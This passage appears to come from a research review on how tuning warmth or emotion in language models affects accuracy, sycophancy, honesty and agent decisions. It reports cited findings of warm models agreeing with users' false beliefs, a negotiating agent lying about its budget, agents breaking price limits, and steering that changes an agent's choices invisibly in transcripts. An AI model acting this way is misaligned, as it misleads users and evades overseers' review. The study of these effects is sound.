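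Researchers could test this by letting people leave whenever they liked, giving every version of the model the same facts, and counting those who left as well as those who stayed. Judging by the variation in Lin and colleagues' Canadian data, the test would need about 1,200 people per version to reliably detect a two-point difference in attitudes. That is 12 times as many as Yazan and colleagues had, but a small fraction of the number in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

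## What else changes when a model's affect is tuned

An instruction about emotion can change a model's decisions as well as its tone. In Luca and colleagues' simulations, angry buyers refused almost every offer and some sellers sold below their own price floors. The side effects depend partly on how a developer sets the emotion.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering

A prompt can affect any part of a model's answer, even though it leaves the model itself unchanged. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, gave two models the same instruction to be warm. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on mathematics rose from 39.0% to 64.6%, probably because the detailed prompt helped it to reason in steps, but its accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43.4% to 21.7%.

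Fine-tuning on example replies changes the model's weights, the numbers it has learned, so the model can pick up anything the examples have in common. If the warm examples also tend to be vague or avoid contradicting the user, the model may learn these traits along with the tone.

Steering acts on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. At a chosen layer of the model, a program replaces the activations h with

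h + λv,

where v is a direction associated with an emotion or manner and λ sets the strength. A negative λ pushes the model the opposite way. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) tried three strengths on three open models, and stronger steering generally produced more visible emotion. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, chose steering over prompting because they could adjust the dose in small steps, and because users could not easily override it with instructions of their own.

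### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran the main study of side effects, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They fine-tuned Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had made public. GPT-4o had first rewritten the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the rewriting instructions, which call for reassurance, validation of the user's feelings and the style of a trusted friend.

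Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer. They also made more mistakes:

| Test | Subject | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical questions | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| MASK Disinformation | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 |

After adjusting for differences between models and tests, Ibrahim and colleagues put the rise in error rates at 7.43 percentage points. This is a large change, since the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which presumably refers to particular models or conditions, because the average rise was no more than 8.6 points on any test. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary for general readers, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of a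 user who asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one may treat it as an interesting idea.

The researchers then added a personal remark to each question. When the user expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than that of the original models. Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly, and it narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

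In another version, the user stated a wrong belief, such as suggesting London when asking for the capital of France. The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 6.8 points when the user expressed neither a belief nor an emotion, so only about four points come from agreeing with the user. When the user expressed both a wrong belief and an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points. A sad customer who wrongly believes that a bicycle comes with a warranty may therefore be especially likely to get a wrong answer from a warm sales agent.

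Standard tests would have missed most of this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and a mathematics test, apart from an 8.6-point drop for Llama-8b on MMLU, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the rise in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

To check whether any fine-tuning would do the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. This is good evidence that the conversations or the training process alone don't explain the damage, but it doesn't completely isolate the effect of warmth. A direct style may itself make a model more likely to correct people, as the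 improvement in Llama-70b suggests. GPT-4o's cold training also used a lower learning rate than its warm training (a multiplier of 0.1 instead of 0.25), which would tend to change the model less.

Putting the warmth instructions in a prompt instead had weaker and less consistent effects. Even so, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b when users stated wrong beliefs.

### Whether the training recipe is to blame

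A more neutral control would train the model on the original replies. Shi and colleagues trained three small models this way, using 15,870 conversations from the same source. They also built a second dataset of 4,803 examples that resemble the tasks in their tests, and had GPT-4o write warm replies to them. The table gives the accuracy each model lost, averaged over the three factual tests that both studies used (TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA).

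| Model | Original replies | Warm replies | Warm replies, task-matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3 points | 6.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 points | 6.3 points | 1.0 point |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 9.0 points | 5.3 points | 0.7 points |
| Average | 6.3 points | 5.9 points | 0.6 points |

Training on the original replies did as much damage as training on the warm ones, and warm training on task-matched data did almost none. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage comes mainly from the mismatch between the training data, which are multi-turn conversations, and the tests, which are single questions.

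That may be true of their models and still not explain Ibrahim and colleagues' result. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations, and their models had only about 8 billion parameters. The cold-trained models in the earlier study were larger and lost little or no accuracy, so the milder training doesn't seem to be harmful by itself. Shi and colleagues also made TruthfulQA and MedQA multiple choice, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues asked for free-text answers, in which a warm model can more easily soften a correction.

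Shi and colleagues' results also provide little evidence about whether warmth makes models more agreeable. They tested for sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user regardless of the facts. The models already sided with the user at least 93% of the time before warm training, so the training could hardly have raised the rate.

Their honesty results are more concerning. The test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states. After warm training on the task-matched data, scores fell by 23 points for Llama, 13 for DeepSeek and 9 for Qwen. The test has only 125 questions, so the smallest drop could be chance, but the largest almost certainly isn't. For all three models, versions trained to vary their tone, for example by being firm with users who push a false claim and warm with those in distress, scored higher than the always-warm versions. The replies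 in the firm examples probably differed in content as well as tone, so tone alone may not explain the higher scores.

The task-matched training may have preserved accuracy partly because it added less warmth. On a judged test of replies to mental health questions, Llama's score rose from 3.47 to 4.28 after warm training on the ordinary conversations, but only to 3.61 after warm training on the task-matched data. Other scorers were more favorable, ranking the warm-trained versions highest in 17 of 18 comparisons.

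Some of the harm could come from the rewriting step. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) had a model rewrite 15,705 pieces of advice in a different style while keeping the verdict and stance. Only 36.5% kept the same persona, and 38% of the stoic replies turned into what the researchers class as healing ones. If GPT-4o similarly softened the advice in Ibrahim and colleagues' data, their models learned softer content as well as a warmer tone. Ibrahim's team compared 50 rewritten messages with the originals, which would catch frequent errors but could miss occasional changes of emphasis. Still, a company that makes its training data this way would get the same side effects.

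Developers who only need a prompt can simply tell the model to be warm about emotional content and direct about facts. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini this instruction, its mathematics score stayed within 1.1 points of the baseline, and its trivia score was the highest of any prompt they tested. Rewarding empathy directly looks riskier. In a preliminary run, Qwen2.5-7B became more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and less honest about its beliefs.

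### Angry agents in a card game

Tuned affect could also change how an agent acts on gains and losses. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the Iowa Gambling Task, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty. The player draws 100 times from four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 per draw but lose money overall because of large penalties. The other two pay $50 per draw and make money overall. A player who learns from the penalties gradually switches to the $50 decks.

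Ho and colleagues induced an emotion by having each model write a short imagined scene that would provoke it, without naming it. The scene stayed in the conversation as the model's own statement while the model played the game. As a check, the same model rated the emotion on two scales, from unpleasant (−1) to pleasant (1) and from calm (0) to highly activated (1), with sample descriptions to anchor the ratings. Each of six models did this 40 times per emotion. Ratings for angry scenes were far from neutral and close to one another. Two models' ratings of anger and sadness overlapped, so the researchers left those models out of the game.

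The check shows that a model can write an angry scene and recognize it as angry, but not that anything like anger lasts through 100 draws. The model's own ratings are also weaker evidence than human ratings would be.

Four models played the game, each in three agent designs that differed in how they remembered and reasoned about earlier draws. On average, emotion had no significant effect on their choices. But with 18 games per condition, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed moderate effects. In the human study that Ho and colleagues followed, happy people improved faster early on than sad people did.

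Anger did make a difference in some combinations of model and design:

- **Penalties.** Some GPT-oss-20b agents chose mostly bad decks in the first 20 draws. In the next 20, the angry ones were slower to switch to good decks than the neutral ones. Qwen3-4B showed a weaker, non-significant version of this pattern.
- **Exploration.** In the simplest design, angry Qwen agents tried fewer decks in the first ten draws. Angry Qwen2.5-7B agents also settled on one deck about 11 draws sooner than neutral ones.
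- **Reversals.** In the same design, angry GPT-oss-20b agents explored more and settled later.

The result for Qwen2.5-7B has a p-value of 0.0003, so it would survive a correction for testing all 12 combinations. But the effect reversed in GPT-oss-20b, so we can't assume that anger makes agents rash in general. The changes in exploration also didn't reliably lead to worse choices later. The neutral agents seem to have played without an imagined scene, so the extra text could explain some of the difference.

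These effects are much smaller than those in Luca and colleagues' simulations. Luca and colleagues told their agents to express the emotion throughout, while Ho and colleagues only put an angry scene in their agents' context. An instruction to act angry may therefore affect decisions far more than an angry conversation does.

### Emotion directions inside a model

Researchers usually find a steering direction by averaging a model's activations over many emotional texts and subtracting the average for other texts. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) did this with 7,417 texts, each labelled with one of eight emotions. For each emotion, it subtracted the average of the other seven emotions from the average for that one. If angry texts averaged (3, 1) on two activations and the other emotions averaged (1, 1), the direction for anger would be (2, 0). Real models have thousands of activations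 at each layer.

The steering direction contains whatever distinguishes the angry texts, which may include refusals and threats as well as tone. This is one reason to expect steering to change the model's behavior.

Anthropic researchers studied such directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). As Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms* explains, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for emotion concepts in the model's activations as it processed text. They found internal representations that predicted the model's preferences. Berg and Kaiser's *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) reports that changing these representations changed the model's preferences and other behavior. The intervention matters because a representation that only predicted behavior might be a by-product of the actual cause.

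Berg and Kaiser's experiments on seven open models show how far such an effect can reach. They built a steering direction from 448 short passages about states such as contentment and dread, and removed patterns that were also common in neutral text. The model then described two zones with meaningless names, six times each. They steered it toward positive or negative states while it processed one of the zones, then switched the steering off before asking which zone it would like to continue in.

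Models tended to choose a zone that came with positive steering and avoid one that came with negative steering, partly because steering had changed their descriptions of the zones. But five of the seven models still showed a robust effect when Berg and Kaiser kept every visible word the same and steered only the model's processing of the text. This steering changed the stored results of earlier computation, which a model reuses as a conversation continues.

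Steering a bargaining agent toward sadness could therefore change which offers it accepts, even if its messages look normal and the steering has stopped. Someone who read only the transcript might not notice the change. This is also a reason to use separate models for decisions and wording, rather than switching steering on and off in a single model.

None of this shows that a model feels anything. A model needs some representation of sadness to predict what a sad character will write, and researchers find these directions with text about emotions. The influence of such a representation on choices doesn't establish whether any experience comes with it. Berg and Kaiser also found that the effect on the model's choice was about as large when the passages described another person's visit to the zone. The model therefore seems to have stored something like "this zone is good" rather than a memory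 of having felt good there.

The best evidence on the other side is that one model, given the tools to steer itself, regularly removed negative steering, and more often than it removed steering in random directions. Researchers treat an animal's efforts to escape a state as a sign that the state is bad. But the model did not seek out positive steering, and Berg and Kaiser leave the question of subjective experience open.

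### What a test of tuned affect should record

A trial of an emotional sales agent should measure its accuracy as well as the prices it negotiates. Hackenburg and colleagues found that prompting models to rely on facts made them less accurate in political persuasion, so the neutral and factual versions need checking too. Each version should give free-text answers to questions with known answers, with and without a sad remark and a false belief from the customer. If the neutral agent is wrong 20% of the time, reliably detecting a rise of 7 percentage points takes about 570 questions per version, or fewer if both versions answer the same questions, and this costs little compared with recruiting people to bargain.

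The trial should also count how often the agent breaks its limits, such as by selling below cost, buying over budget or making promises the company didn't authorize. It should count false claims about the agent's own position too. A company that deployed NegotiationArena's desperate buyer, for example, would be responsible for the buyer's lie about its budget.

The interests of the person talking to the model are harder to measure, because they can differ from what that person enjoys at the time. Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk with a version of Llama-3.1-70B every weekday for four weeks. The researchers steered the model to one of five levels, from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. People rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones, but no more helpful. The gap in engagement shrank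 from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth.

People who talked with the relationship-seeking versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and more interest in future AI companionship. Their emotional and social health was no better after the month. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less. A test limited to one conversation would have measured the versions' appeal but not these later effects.

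The equivalent for a sale would be to contact buyers a few weeks later, show them the price the neutral agent would have charged, and ask whether they would still buy. The seller could also count how many had asked for a refund.
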